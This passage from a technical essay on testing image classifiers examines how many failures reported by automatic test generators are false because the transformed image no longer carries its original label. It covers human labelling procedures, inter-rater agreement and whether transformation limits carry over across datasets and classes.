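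The tester should still count objects hidden by the fog, because deleting the test would hide a serious problem with the car. If a pedestrian is invisible at 40 metres and the car needs 44 metres to stop, improving the camera model won't help. The developers have to add another sensor, lower the speed or exclude such fog from the operating domain.

For a test of the whole vehicle, the safe action is the better standard. A car that drives at 100 km/h with 50 metres of visibility should fail even if the road is empty. If it slows down enough, it should pass even if its camera never registered the distant pedestrian. Visibility and stopping distance give a specific speed limit, 64 km/h in the example above, whereas RMT's looser rules required only some reduction in speed. The tester also needs to run the same scene in clear weather, because a car that always drives very slowly would pass every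 fog test.

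## How many reported failures are false

Once testers have decided what makes an answer right, people can check the reported failures and count how many are real. DeepTest's developers checked their own program's failures and judged only 2% false. Riccio and Tonella asked outsiders to check five other test generators. For two of the five, the outsiders confirmed fewer than one in ten of the failures reported on photographs of house numbers.

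### Five test generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran each generator until it had produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST digits, 100 for SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), and 20 for ImageNet. Every image in the study was therefore a reported failure. All the MNIST and SVHN tests started from the digit 5, and all the ImageNet tests started from the pizza class.

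Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, change pixels directly. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test a single classifier, so it lost the protection against false failures that it normally gets from comparing several models on the same image.

The researchers recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or said the image did not belong to the task. If one accepted the image and the other rejected it, the researchers left it out. Among the images both people accepted, DLFuzz preserved the label in 99% on MNIST but only 50% on SVHN. For DeepXplore, the figures were 92% and 79%.

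These percentages ignore the images that people could not recognise or did not agree on, so a tester can't use them directly to judge a list of 100 failures. Combining them with the study's counts of valid and invalid images gives a fuller picture, accurate to within about one image:

| Per 100 reported failures | Original label confirmed | New label | No label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
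| DLFuzz, MNIST | 98 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 69 | 6 | 18 | 7 |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 35 | 35 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 41 | 11 | 16 | 32 |

If images with no label also count as false failures, DLFuzz on SVHN had 35 confirmed failures, 38 false ones and 27 undecided, while DeepXplore had 41, 27 and 32. Depending on how many of the undecided images are false failures, between 38% and 65% of DLFuzz's failures were false, and between 27% and 59% of DeepXplore's. DeepXplore's label preservation rate was 79%, compared with 50% for DLFuzz, but it had only six more confirmed failures because it also produced more images that people could not recognise.

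Some of the 38 may still be real errors, because Riccio and Tonella counted how often the original label still applied, not how often the classifier's answer matched the new label.

DLFuzz lost half of its labels on SVHN but just one on MNIST. The SVHN result is surprising because DLFuzz adds only faint noise, which rarely adds a new stroke to a digit. Some of the house numbers may have been hard to read even before the noise was added, since the images are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. Jacobsen and colleagues had people label unaltered digits as well as altered ones, but Riccio and Tonella did not, so we can't tell how many of the original 5s people would have misread. If someone misread a 5 that the noise had not really changed, the old label was still right and the failure was real, so the count of 38 may be too high.

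The other three generators redraw the image instead of editing its pixels. DeepJanus stores a digit as a set of curves and bends them, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values a generative network uses to draw an image. On MNIST, they preserved the label in 93%, 58% and 54% of valid images, respectively. On SVHN, Feature Perturbations preserved the label in 46% of valid images, and Sinvad and DeepJanus in only 9% each, or about six confirmed failures out of 100 for Sinvad and four for DeepJanus. On ImageNet, all four generators that could handle photographs preserved the label in at least 83%.

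The samples are small. DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN comes from 70 valid images, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 61%. On ImageNet it preserved 19 of 20 labels, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 76%. The results for the digit 5, which one more stroke can turn into a 6, may not apply to a 0 or a 7, and the results for pizza may not apply to other photographs. Riccio and Tonella also let each generator run for as long as it needed, so their counts cover only the failures of one classifier per dataset, not changed images in general.

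### Validators that accept the wrong digit

Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic filters for removing false failures, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier, and reject any image that the autoencoder cannot rebuild well. SelfOracle sets its threshold to reject only about one in 10,000 ordinary images. DAIV also needs images from a different task, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and uses the threshold that best separates them from ordinary images.

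Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers. People agreed on whether 74 of these were valid and accepted 67, but only about six still had the label 5. The validators were therefore mostly right that the pictures showed house numbers. They measure how well a picture fits the training data as a whole, without using the source image or its label, so a clear 1 fits as well as a clear 5.

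The validators also often misjudged validity itself. Of the MNIST images from DeepXplore, people accepted 75 as digits and rejected 18. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones, and DAIV did slightly worse. MNIST digits have a black background, so the autoencoders had never learned to rebuild a readable digit on a grey background. An almost uniformly white image may be easy to rebuild even though it shows no digit. A tester filtering with SelfOracle would have kept 33 of these 93 images, more than half of them unrecognisable.

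*XMutant* (2025) found a similar gap with a newer generator. XMutant uses a heat map to find the points that matter most to the classifier, then bends the digit's strokes there. SelfOracle accepted about 95% of the resulting failures. Ten people asked to name the digits recognised about 90% of the images as digits, but only about 70% as the original digit. So roughly 20% of the failures were readable digits with a new label. XMutant's best versions made the classifier fail on 99% of the source digits within 1,000 steps, and a search that succeeds this often is likely to turn some digits into others.

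A validator can do better if it checks the property that determines the correct output. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one for driving scenes redrawn by an image generator. People compared pairs of images and said whether the road still had the same shape and turned the same way. Compared with their answers, the validator wrongly accepted 3% of the images and wrongly discarded 18%.

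### Counts for newer generators

The largest count comes from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Its search starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and changes the image generator's internal values until the classifier gives a different answer. The researchers tried this with variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models (which build a picture by gradually removing noise). Again, two people judged each failure.

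The published results are split by generator and by the size of the first change. Added together, they cover 1,819 reported failures:

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Reported failures | Original label confirmed | New label | No label or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 338 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| SVHN | 95% | 379 | 14% | 21% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 351 | 24% | 25% | 51% |
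| ImageNet, teddy bear | 75% | 371 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 75% | 380 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| All | | 1,819 | 35% | 30% | 35% |

People confirmed only about a third of the failures. The share also varied widely within the same kind of generator. For the diffusion model, people confirmed 65 of 71 pizza failures with small first changes, but four of 95 house-number failures with large ones.

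Starting with a smaller change had little effect on the share of reported failures that people confirmed. They confirmed 38% when the first change was small and 33% when it was ten times as large. The search doubles its step whenever it stops making progress, so a small first change does not limit how much the image eventually changes.

Some of the labels may have been wrong before the search began. The variational autoencoders started from real test images with known labels, but the other two kinds of generator created their own source images from a class name or a written prompt. The researchers kept the generated images that the classifier labelled as intended. An ambiguous image of a teddy bear could therefore be kept if the classifier labelled it "teddy bear", even though its correct label was doubtful.

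In 2026, Weissl and colleagues compared three generators on ImageNet. Human raters judged that the label was preserved in 79% of the failures from the team's own program, HyNeA, 46% of those from GIFTbench and 29% of those from Mimicry. The 20 raters saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry across two surveys, but only four from GIFTbench, which could generate only two of the ten classes. The 46% is therefore very weak evidence about GIFTbench. The raters' agreement was also only fair (a kappa of 0.34).

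Mimicry did better on simpler pictures in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), which tested pulling each generated image towards the generator's average picture to make it more typical. People checked 25 failures at each of eight settings. Over all settings, they accepted 62% of the digits, 60% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 97% of those from Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On digits, the share rose from 11 out of 25 without any pull to 20 out of 25 at the best setting. With so few images per setting, luck may account for part of that improvement.

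All of these images had passed an automatic screen that included an SSIM threshold of 0.95, yet people rejected more than a third of the digits. A high similarity score therefore did not ensure that a person would accept the image, and it would not show whether a pedestrian had been erased.

Other recent comparisons do not check labels. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepHunter, Sinvad and two other generators using four measures. Two count how often the classifier fails, and two measure how much the image has changed. A generator that turned 5s into clear 6s with a few small strokes could score well on all four.

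False failures are also common in tests of language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a manual check of 967 reported failures, which confirmed 62% of them. The most common cause of the false ones was a faulty change to the input text, similar to changing an image so that its label no longer applies.

### Why better models make the problem worse

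The share of false failures depends on the model as well as on the generator. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 follow-up images, and 20 of them now show something else. A good model gives the new, correct label for those 20, and the test reports 20 false failures. The real failures come from the other 980 images, and their number depends on how often the model is wrong:

| Model's error rate | Real failures | False failures | Share of failures that are false |
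|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

If b is the share of follow-up images with a new label, and e is the model's error rate on the rest, then

share of false failures = b / (b + e(1 − b))

About half the reported failures are false when the share of images whose correct label changed equals the model's error rate on the other images, for example when both are 2%. As developers improve the model, the false share grows because only the real failures disappear.

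False failures also distort comparisons between models. The model with a 10% error rate has 118 reported failures and the one with a 1% error rate has 30. A team that counts failures would conclude that the better model makes about a quarter as many mistakes, when it really makes a tenth as many.

Riccio and Tonella had seen this effect in an earlier study of DeepJanus, *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). They trained two classifiers on the same digits, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%, and selected 90 failures of each. One person then named the digit in each image. People failed to recognise the original digit in 21 of the better classifier's 90 images and 8 of the weaker one's. When they did recognise it, their average confidence on a scale from −2 to 2 was 0.5 for the better classifier's images and 1.5 for the weaker one's.

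The researchers repeated the comparison with two versions of a steering model in a simulator, where DeepJanus altered the shape of the road until the car left its lane. They used a rule instead of human judges to decide which roads were valid. A road was invalid if it had a curve tighter than American design guidelines recommend for the car's speed. At 15 miles per hour, that meant a radius below 47 feet (14 metres). Of the better model's 142 failures, 141 were on invalid roads, compared with 173 of the weaker model's 229. The better model's only failure on a valid road was on one that met the guideline by about 11 centimetres.

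DeepJanus keeps changing a digit or a road until the model fails, whereas the example with 1,000 images uses a fixed set. A better model therefore requires larger changes, which are more likely to make the digit's label wrong or the road invalid.

The benchmark of generative models fits this pattern only loosely. People confirmed the most failures for ImageNet, where the classifier was weakest, but they confirmed more for MNIST than for SVHN, even though the MNIST classifier was more accurate. The datasets also differ in how readable their images are, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the model.

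Wrong labels cause the same problem in ordinary test sets of unchanged images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on part of ImageNet, where the best scored 97% or more. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes. At 97% accuracy, wrong or missing labels on about 1.5% of the images are enough to account for half of the reported mistakes.

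### Checking the failures instead of a random sample

Checking a random sample of a generator's images can understate how many of a classifier's reported failures are false. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that describes a photograph in words, has a language model change a detail such as the weather or a bird's colour, and generates a new image from the edited description. People found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images had kept their label, but when they checked images that the classifier ResNet18 had got wrong, they judged only 82.7% valid.

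We would expect a lower share of valid images among the failures than among all the images, but the two figures cannot both be right. ResNet18 failed on 53% of all the images. If 17% of those failures were invalid, at least 9% of all the images were invalid, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images. People found one, and chance cannot explain a gap that large.

If only one image in 300 loses its label, the share of reported failures that are false still depends on the model's error rate. Fewer than 1% would be false for ResNet18, which failed on more than half the images, but a quarter would be false for a model with an error rate of 1%.

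Baresi and colleagues asked people whether particular objects remained in driving scenes after transformation. Vehicles remained in all 24 images on which the judges agreed, but pedestrians remained in only 11 of 13. The tested model's misclassification rate for pedestrians was 34 percentage points higher in the transformed scenes than in the originals. Some of these errors may involve pedestrians the generator had removed.

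Ruling out this problem for a good model would take a very large random sample. If the model's error rate is 1% and the tester wants fewer than 10% of the reported failures to be false, no more than about one follow-up image in 900 can lose its label. To establish this with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 2,700 random images and find none that had lost its label. Checking the reported failures directly takes much less work, since the better model in the 1,000-image example has only 30 of them.

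## How the labelling procedure affects the verdict

The share of failures reported as valid can depend heavily on how a study counts the images its assessors disagree about. In Riccio and Tonella's study of 100 house-number images from DeepXplore, both assessors accepted 52 as valid, both rejected 16, and they disagreed about 32. Riccio and Tonella left out the 32 and reported that 77% were valid (52 of 68). *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* also describes disputed images as excluded, but it divides by all the failures, which would give 52% for the same answers.

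Studies also differ in what they show people, which answers they allow and how long people may look. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used a timed test to compare people with image classifiers on twelve kinds of image change. Hu and colleagues adapted this test.

| Study | Original shown alongside | Possible answers | Viewing time | People per image | Disputed images |
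|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | No | Ten digits or "not a digit"; four options for photographs | No stated limit | 2 | Dropped |
| *Benchmarking Generative AI Models* | No | Ten classes or "invalid"; 11 options for ImageNet | No stated limit | 2 | Counted as not valid |
| Hu and colleagues | No | "Car" or "not car" | 200 ms | 5 | Included in the average |
| Geirhos and colleagues | No | 16 classes | 200 ms | Varies | Included in the average |
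| Ghobari and colleagues (power lines) | Yes | "OK" or "invalid" | No stated limit | 2, then experts | Dropped |

### Seeing the original

Someone who sees only the changed image can describe what it shows but can't tell what is missing. If a pedestrian has been removed from a street scene, the street still looks normal to a person who never saw the original, while someone who sees both images can easily spot the missing pedestrian.

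Seeing the original image can also bias annotators toward the old label. After seeing a car in the clear photograph, a person may take a faint grey patch in the foggy one for the same car. Too many old labels can then seem intact, so that false failures are counted as real ones. The ACDC annotators avoided this by starting with the foggy image, before the clear photograph could influence them.

Showing people the same picture twice carries a similar risk. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed people each picture briefly and then again without a time limit, and acknowledges that the first viewing could have affected the later answers.

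### Which classes are on the list

ImageNet's thousand classes, unlike the ten digits, are too many to list on a screen. So for photographs, Riccio and Tonella offered the expected class, the class the classifier predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". The later benchmark replaced the single predicted class with the eight classes the classifier predicted most often.

For pizza, Riccio and Tonella's two generators based on BigGAN, a generative network, kept the label in 25 of 26 valid images, while the benchmark's BigGAN generator kept it in 80 of 163. The benchmark's longer list of options may have contributed to the difference, since it gave people more ways to say that the picture was no longer a pizza. But the two studies also used different classifiers and searched for failures differently, so measuring the list's effect would require showing people the same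 images with both lists.

A short list of labels can also lead people to choose an answer they would not have thought of themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes an experiment with meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Given a few labels to choose from, people picked the network's label, such as "crossword puzzle", more often than chance. They picked it because it was the best label available, not because they believed they were looking at a crossword puzzle. In a test of a classifier, the same effect would make the predicted class look like the correct new label, and the tester would dismiss a real error as a false failure.

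The other label options should therefore be plausible too. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives for a pattern that a network had labelled "volcano". All of them share the pattern's glowing orange curve.

### Forced answers and guesses

If people have to choose a class, some will guess correctly on images they cannot read. With k equally likely options and a share r of readable images, the share of correct answers is

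r + (1 − r) / k

If 60 of 100 images are readable and people guess on the rest, they get 80% right on average with two options and 62.5% with 16. Geirhos and colleagues told people to guess if they were unsure, which is reasonable when comparing them with a classifier that also has to answer. A tester who knows the number of options can roughly correct the average for guessing, but can't tell which individual answers were guesses.

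Forced answers become a problem when someone reuses them as labels, as Ghobari and colleagues did with the CIFAR-10 answers from Hu and colleagues' experiment. If frost has made a cat unrecognisable, people may still say "not car" because they see no car. Since that matches the answer for the clear picture, the pair counts as valid. Half of the source images in that experiment showed something other than a car, so the 80.7% of pairs that counted as valid may include many unreadable pictures. Such pictures may also help explain why the image-comparison metrics hardly correlated with the CIFAR-10 labels.

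An "invalid" option means labellers don't have to guess, but they differ in how sure they need to be before they name an object. This option also combines clear pictures of something outside the task with pictures that nobody can make out. Separate options would show whether the transformation had replaced the object or hidden it.

Forced choices can still be useful as a follow-up question. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people chose which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a given class, and slight changes to the pictures biased their choices even with unlimited viewing time. So a tester could ask people who answer "cannot tell" for their best guess. If the guesses are right more often than chance, the images still contain some information about the class.

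### The 200 millisecond limit

Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. This was meant to limit feedback in the brain, where later stages send signals back to earlier ones, because the networks they tested process an image in a single pass from input to output. They cite criticism of this argument in a footnote, so it is not settled that a brief glance makes people see the way a network does.

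Firestone makes a more general case for matching conditions. He distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it shows in a particular test. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity that they are too clumsy to show when handling objects. A fair comparison between people and machines should allow for such obstacles, for example by giving people only a brief look and limiting them to the kinds of answers a machine can give.

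Firestone wants to know whether people and machines process images alike, and he separates this from the engineering question of building good machines. A tester who needs a correct label needs to know what the image contains. Firestone's distinction therefore counts against limiting how long labellers see an image, because a mistake after 200 milliseconds may come from the short look instead of the picture. He describes pictures of cats that researchers had altered so that people who saw them only briefly classified them as dogs. A panel working under a time limit would record "dog" as the new label, and a classifier that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

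People recognise clear pictures almost as well after a glance as after a longer look. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), their accuracy after 100 milliseconds was already about 92% of their accuracy after two seconds. Difficult pictures take longer. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used small crops, close to the smallest piece of a photograph that people can still recognise. People recognised 32% of them after 200 milliseconds, 46% after 500 and more than half after a second. They did significantly better with unlimited time than with two seconds. When noise followed the 200 millisecond view, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, none of the crops counted as recognised.

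These crops are an extreme case, but heavily changed test images may be similar. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020) also found that people's accuracy on small, slightly noisy CIFAR-10 pictures tended to rise as the time they had to respond increased from 200 milliseconds to a second.

Hu and colleagues timed the viewing of the source images as well, but timing still affects the verdict if damaged images need more time than clear ones. It probably makes their limits on image damage stricter than untimed viewing would, so a tester who follows them may leave out images that people could read with a longer look. Small experiments tend to have the opposite effect, because they miss drops in accuracy and so set the limits too loosely. Without an untimed comparison, nobody can say which effect is larger.

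Limiting how long people can look at an image saves little time. In the experiment with unusual poses, people took 2.0 seconds on average with no time limit. Each of Geirhos and colleagues' timed trials lasted 2.2 seconds, because people still needed time to answer. Timed tests also require precise control of the display. Geirhos and colleagues worked in a laboratory because they considered Amazon Mechanical Turk too unreliable for controlling presentation times, viewing angles and attention. Hu and colleagues, however, ran their version on Mechanical Turk.

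Viewing time is a useful measure of how difficult an image is. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* measures the minimum viewing time people need to classify each image. A tester could record this time separately and report whether a model fails mainly on images that people also need longer to classify.

### How many people, and how to check their attention

Suppose each person independently has the same chance of judging correctly whether an image kept its label. The number of people then affects the result as follows:

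| Chance that one person is right | Two people agree on the right answer | Two people disagree | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 97% | 99% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 65% | 68% |

A third labeller settles most disputes over easy images, but for hard images even a majority of five is often wrong. When the vote is close, the split describes the image better than the winning label does. Adding labellers also doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

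Riccio and Tonella put one attention check, an image with an obvious answer, into each survey of about ten test images. Someone clicking at random among ten digits and "not a digit" would pass the check one time in 11. Three checks would reduce that to one in 1,331. If the only options are "car" and "not car", a random clicker passes a single check half the time. It then takes ten checks to reduce the chance to about one in a thousand.

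Attention checks catch people who are not looking, but not those who misunderstand the question, which practice helps with. Geirhos and colleagues had people name all the categories first and then practise for about ten minutes. Mixing in unaltered source images shows how often people misread the originals. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* also recommends asking people to rate how difficult the task is. On a single image, this rating could distinguish a confident "5" from a reluctant one.

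### Who could see the cracks in the power lines

Labellers needed instruction to judge HiL-TV's power-line images. Ghobari and colleagues gave two people from outside the research team written rules and about three hours of training to check the 7,623 images with added weather. The labellers had to reject an image if important parts of the equipment were missing, if new objects had appeared, or if it was badly blurred, distorted or unnaturally lit. Otherwise they marked it "ok".

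To measure how well the two agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "ok" answers but gave them out at random. Suppose they judge 100 images:

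| | Second labeller: ok | Second labeller: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: ok** | 53 | 8 |
| **First labeller: invalid** | 7 | 32 |

The two labellers agree on 85 of the 100 images, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.85. The first labels 61% of them "ok" and the second 60%, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 0.522. Kappa is then 0.328 / 0.478, or 0.69.

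The power-line labellers also had a kappa of 0.69, which Ghobari and colleagues call substantial agreement. But kappa depends on the mix of good and bad images. If the labellers had both accepted 80 images, both rejected five and disagreed on the other 15, with each accepting about half of those, they would still have agreed on 85, but kappa would be only 0.31. So when nearly all the images in a study are good, a low kappa is not clear evidence of careless labelling.

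A high kappa does not mean that the labels are right. SmartInside AI's software looks for faults such as cracked insulators, and the two labellers lacked the expertise to judge whether a crack was still visible after snow was added to the image. If both failed to notice that a crack had disappeared, they would have agreed on a wrong label. Company experts therefore checked the defects in all the images that the labellers had passed. After this check, 54.2% of the 6,493 undisputed pairs were judged valid.

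The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many images the experts rejected after the labellers had passed them. If the two labellers were about equally strict, they would have passed 53 of the 85 agreed images, much as in the example above. The experts would have kept 46 (54.2%), rejecting about one in eight of those the labellers passed. The paper's text gives the share of disputed images as about 13%, although the drop from 7,623 to 6,493 is 14.8%. With 13%, the same calculation suggests that the experts rejected about a quarter. Either way, lay labellers alone would have let many wrong labels into the test set.

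The experts did not check the images that the labellers had rejected, so the procedure corrected only mistaken acceptances. An expert might have seen a crack clearly in a picture that a lay person considered too blurred. The labelling rules also combined several questions. If an image has strange lighting but a clearly visible crack, the pair counts as invalid, even though a fault detector that misses the crack has made a real error.

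### What to do with disputed images

Dropping images that assessors disagree on removes the borderline cases. If each assessor independently accepts an image with probability p, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is about 2% for an image that nearly everyone accepts (p = 0.99) and 50% for one that divides people evenly. The remaining images are therefore clearer than the original set, but a search for failures may well produce many unclear images.

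Excluding the pairs that labellers disagreed on also makes any program tested on the remaining images look more accurate. HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy with a fifth of the power-line pairs labelled by hand, but the set no longer included the 14.8% that labellers had disagreed on. If HiL-TV did no better than chance on those, its accuracy on all 7,623 pairs would be about 89%.

Testers can report a range instead. If N is the number of images, V the number that the assessors agreed were valid and D the number in dispute, the valid share lies between

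V / N and (V + D) / N

This gives 46% to 61% for the power-line images and 52% to 84% for DeepXplore's house numbers. For Sinvad's 20 ImageNet pictures, half of which the assessors disagreed on, it gives 30% to 80%. The published figure for Sinvad, 60%, came from only ten pictures. These ranges do not account for cases where both assessors made the same mistake, or for chance in a small sample.

A tester can narrow the range by having experts check a random sample of the disputed images. Suppose they check 100 of the 1,130 disputed power-line images and accept 40. Then about 452 of the 1,130 are probably valid, which puts the overall share of valid images near 52%.

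Disagreements about the class need to be treated separately from disagreements about validity. If one person reads a digit as 5 and another as 6, they agree that the image is valid but not on whether it kept its label. Readers can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement only if they have the full record of answers.

### A protocol for checking reported failures

1. **Decide which label matters and find people who can judge it.** Anyone can read a digit, but cracks in insulators need an expert. Test the assessors on unaltered images with known labels, which also shows how often people misread the originals.

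2. **Show the changed image alone, with no time limit.** The old answer then can't influence people, and a slow reading still counts. Let them zoom in, since a small object may decide the label.

3. **Offer all the classes if possible.** Otherwise, include the expected class, the predicted class and several plausible alternatives, in random order. Add "something else" and "cannot tell", so that people don't have to guess and the tester can distinguish a replaced object from a hidden one.

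4. **Then show the original alongside and ask what has disappeared, appeared or moved.** Keep both answers. Only this comparison can reveal an erased pedestrian, while the earlier answer shows what someone could read without help. Ask about realism separately, because an unnatural picture can still expose a real error.

5. **Use at least three people who work independently.** Include enough obvious images that random clicking would rarely pass. Bring in two more people for disputed images, and have experts settle the rest or a random sample of them.

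6. **Have experts check a sample of the agreed answers too, both accepted and rejected.** Agreement can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes, and checking only the accepted images would miss good tests that people had thrown out.

7. **Publish the number of images with the original label, a new label, no label and no agreement, and give the range for the share of false failures.** Readers can then apply their own rule to the disputed images. For the 30 reported failures of the better model in the earlier example, three people spending 20 seconds on each image would need half an hour of work in total, plus the time for disputes and expert checks.

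## Whether limits carry over to other images, classes and combinations

Checking reported failures by hand is quick, but people have to start again whenever a new version of the model produces new failures. Setting a limit on the transformation takes more work at first, but testers can then reuse it. The work this saves depends on how widely the limit holds. If every new camera, class and pair of effects needs its own experiment, a team might as well check the failures by hand.

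### From one dataset to another

Hu and colleagues designed their visual-change score, Δv, to be independent of particular images and transformations. If that were enough, one limit would serve for any collection of photographs. But when they asked people to spot cars in ImageNet photographs and in the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, they found different limits:

| Transformation | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Keeping the answer, ImageNet | Keeping the answer, CIFAR-10 |
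|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

People's accuracy fell at a lower Δv on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet for all four transformations, probably because pictures 32 pixels wide already look blurry and have little detail to lose. If a tester applied the ImageNet limit for JPEG compression to CIFAR-10 and spread the tests evenly between 0 and 0.94, about 36% of the images would be past the point where people got worse. Using the CIFAR-10 limit on ImageNet would be safe but would leave the same 36% of the range untested.

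Small images do not always need a tighter limit, though. The limit for keeping the same answer under a change of contrast rises from 0.28 on ImageNet to 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The 0.28 may be a chance result, but a tester with only the ImageNet figure could not have known that.

The limits were stable across random subsets of ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues conclude that a tester can reuse a limit for new images of the same kind, such as road scenes from one region taken by cameras of the same resolution and quality. They say that the limits do not carry over to other kinds of images, and that each combination of task, image type and transformation needs its own data. By that standard, a carmaker that switches to a camera of different resolution or quality would have to repeat the experiment.

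Hu and colleagues asked people only to say "car" or "not car", a simplification they made to stay within their labelling budget. Telling a taxi from a police car depends on smaller details, which frost would hide sooner. The limits from this task are therefore probably too loose for a classifier that has to choose among a thousand classes.

Limits expressed as percentages have a similar problem. A crop that keeps 8% of the area of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph leaves a square of about 63 by 63 pixels, while the same crop of a CIFAR-10 picture leaves 9 by 9.

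### Half turns and mirror images

For some transformations, the right limit depends on what the image shows:

| Source image | After a half turn | After mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | Not a digit |
| 4 | Not a digit | Not a digit |
| "No entry" sign (a white bar on a red disc) | Same sign | Same sign |
| Sign with an arrow pointing left | Arrow pointing right | Arrow pointing right |
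| Speed limit of 80 | "08", not a real limit | "08", not a real limit |

An invariance relation is right for the 8 and the "no entry" sign. The 6 and the arrow need an equivariance relation that replaces the old label with the new one. The tester should leave out images that no longer belong to any class.

Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, applied this idea to training. They rotated handwritten 6s and 9s by up to 45 degrees either way and all other digits by any angle. They then trained two networks that learned how much rotation to allow. One learned a single range for all digits, about 120 degrees either way. The other learned a separate range for each digit, and its ranges for 6s and 9s were close to 45 degrees.

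When the researchers rotated a 6 through a full circle, the network with separate ranges classified it as a 9 once it had turned more than 90 degrees. The network with a single range often still classified it as a 6. At 180 degrees, an invariance test would wrongly fail the first network and wrongly pass the second.

Separate ranges raised accuracy only slightly, from 96.9% to 97.5%. In another experiment, where no digit was rotated by more than 60 degrees, the single range was slightly more accurate (98.6% against 98.2%). Separate ranges seem to be useful mainly when a transformation can turn one class into another.

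Testers should not simply copy transformation ranges from training. Mahan and colleagues would rotate images of spiders freely but not images of dogs, because photographs seldom show dogs upside down and the network's capacity is better used for other things. The label "dog" is still correct when the image is upside down, so a tester who adopted the training range would discard valid tests.

### What training shows about classes

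Developers who transform training images (data augmentation) have to choose how strong the changes may be, and usually choose one setting for all classes. Several studies have looked at how this affects each class.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun ran six ImageNet classifiers on smaller and smaller crops of photographs. Averaged over all classes, the label seemed to disappear once a crop kept less than 30% of the picture. But the classifiers still recognised some classes with 8% left, while accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. They found similar differences between classes when they changed the colours or blanked out a patch.

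The six networks gave similar results for how much of the picture each class needed. But they were all trained on the same photographs, so they may share weaknesses, and people might recognise a class that all six miss. The networks can also rely on the background. If a crop of a boat photograph contains only water, a network may still label it "boat", although a person would say the boat is gone.

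Balestriero and colleagues also trained networks on crops of different sizes. Allowing crops as small as 8% of the image raised average accuracy, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. The best single setting for all classes gave 77.3% overall. Taking each class's best result from any of the networks would give 79.4%.

A class can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to its label. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small, does not alter the images, yet it also lowered accuracy for some classes. For 4.5% of classes with cropping and 30.3% with weight decay, a statistical test on a ResNet-50 network rejected the hypothesis that accuracy had improved. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (Jiang, Ban and Weng, 2024) likewise concludes that augmentation is only one cause of such differences between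 classes.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that random cropping harmed about 12% of ImageNet classes, including "cassette player", which lost 22 percentage points. They saw no pattern in the names of the affected classes.

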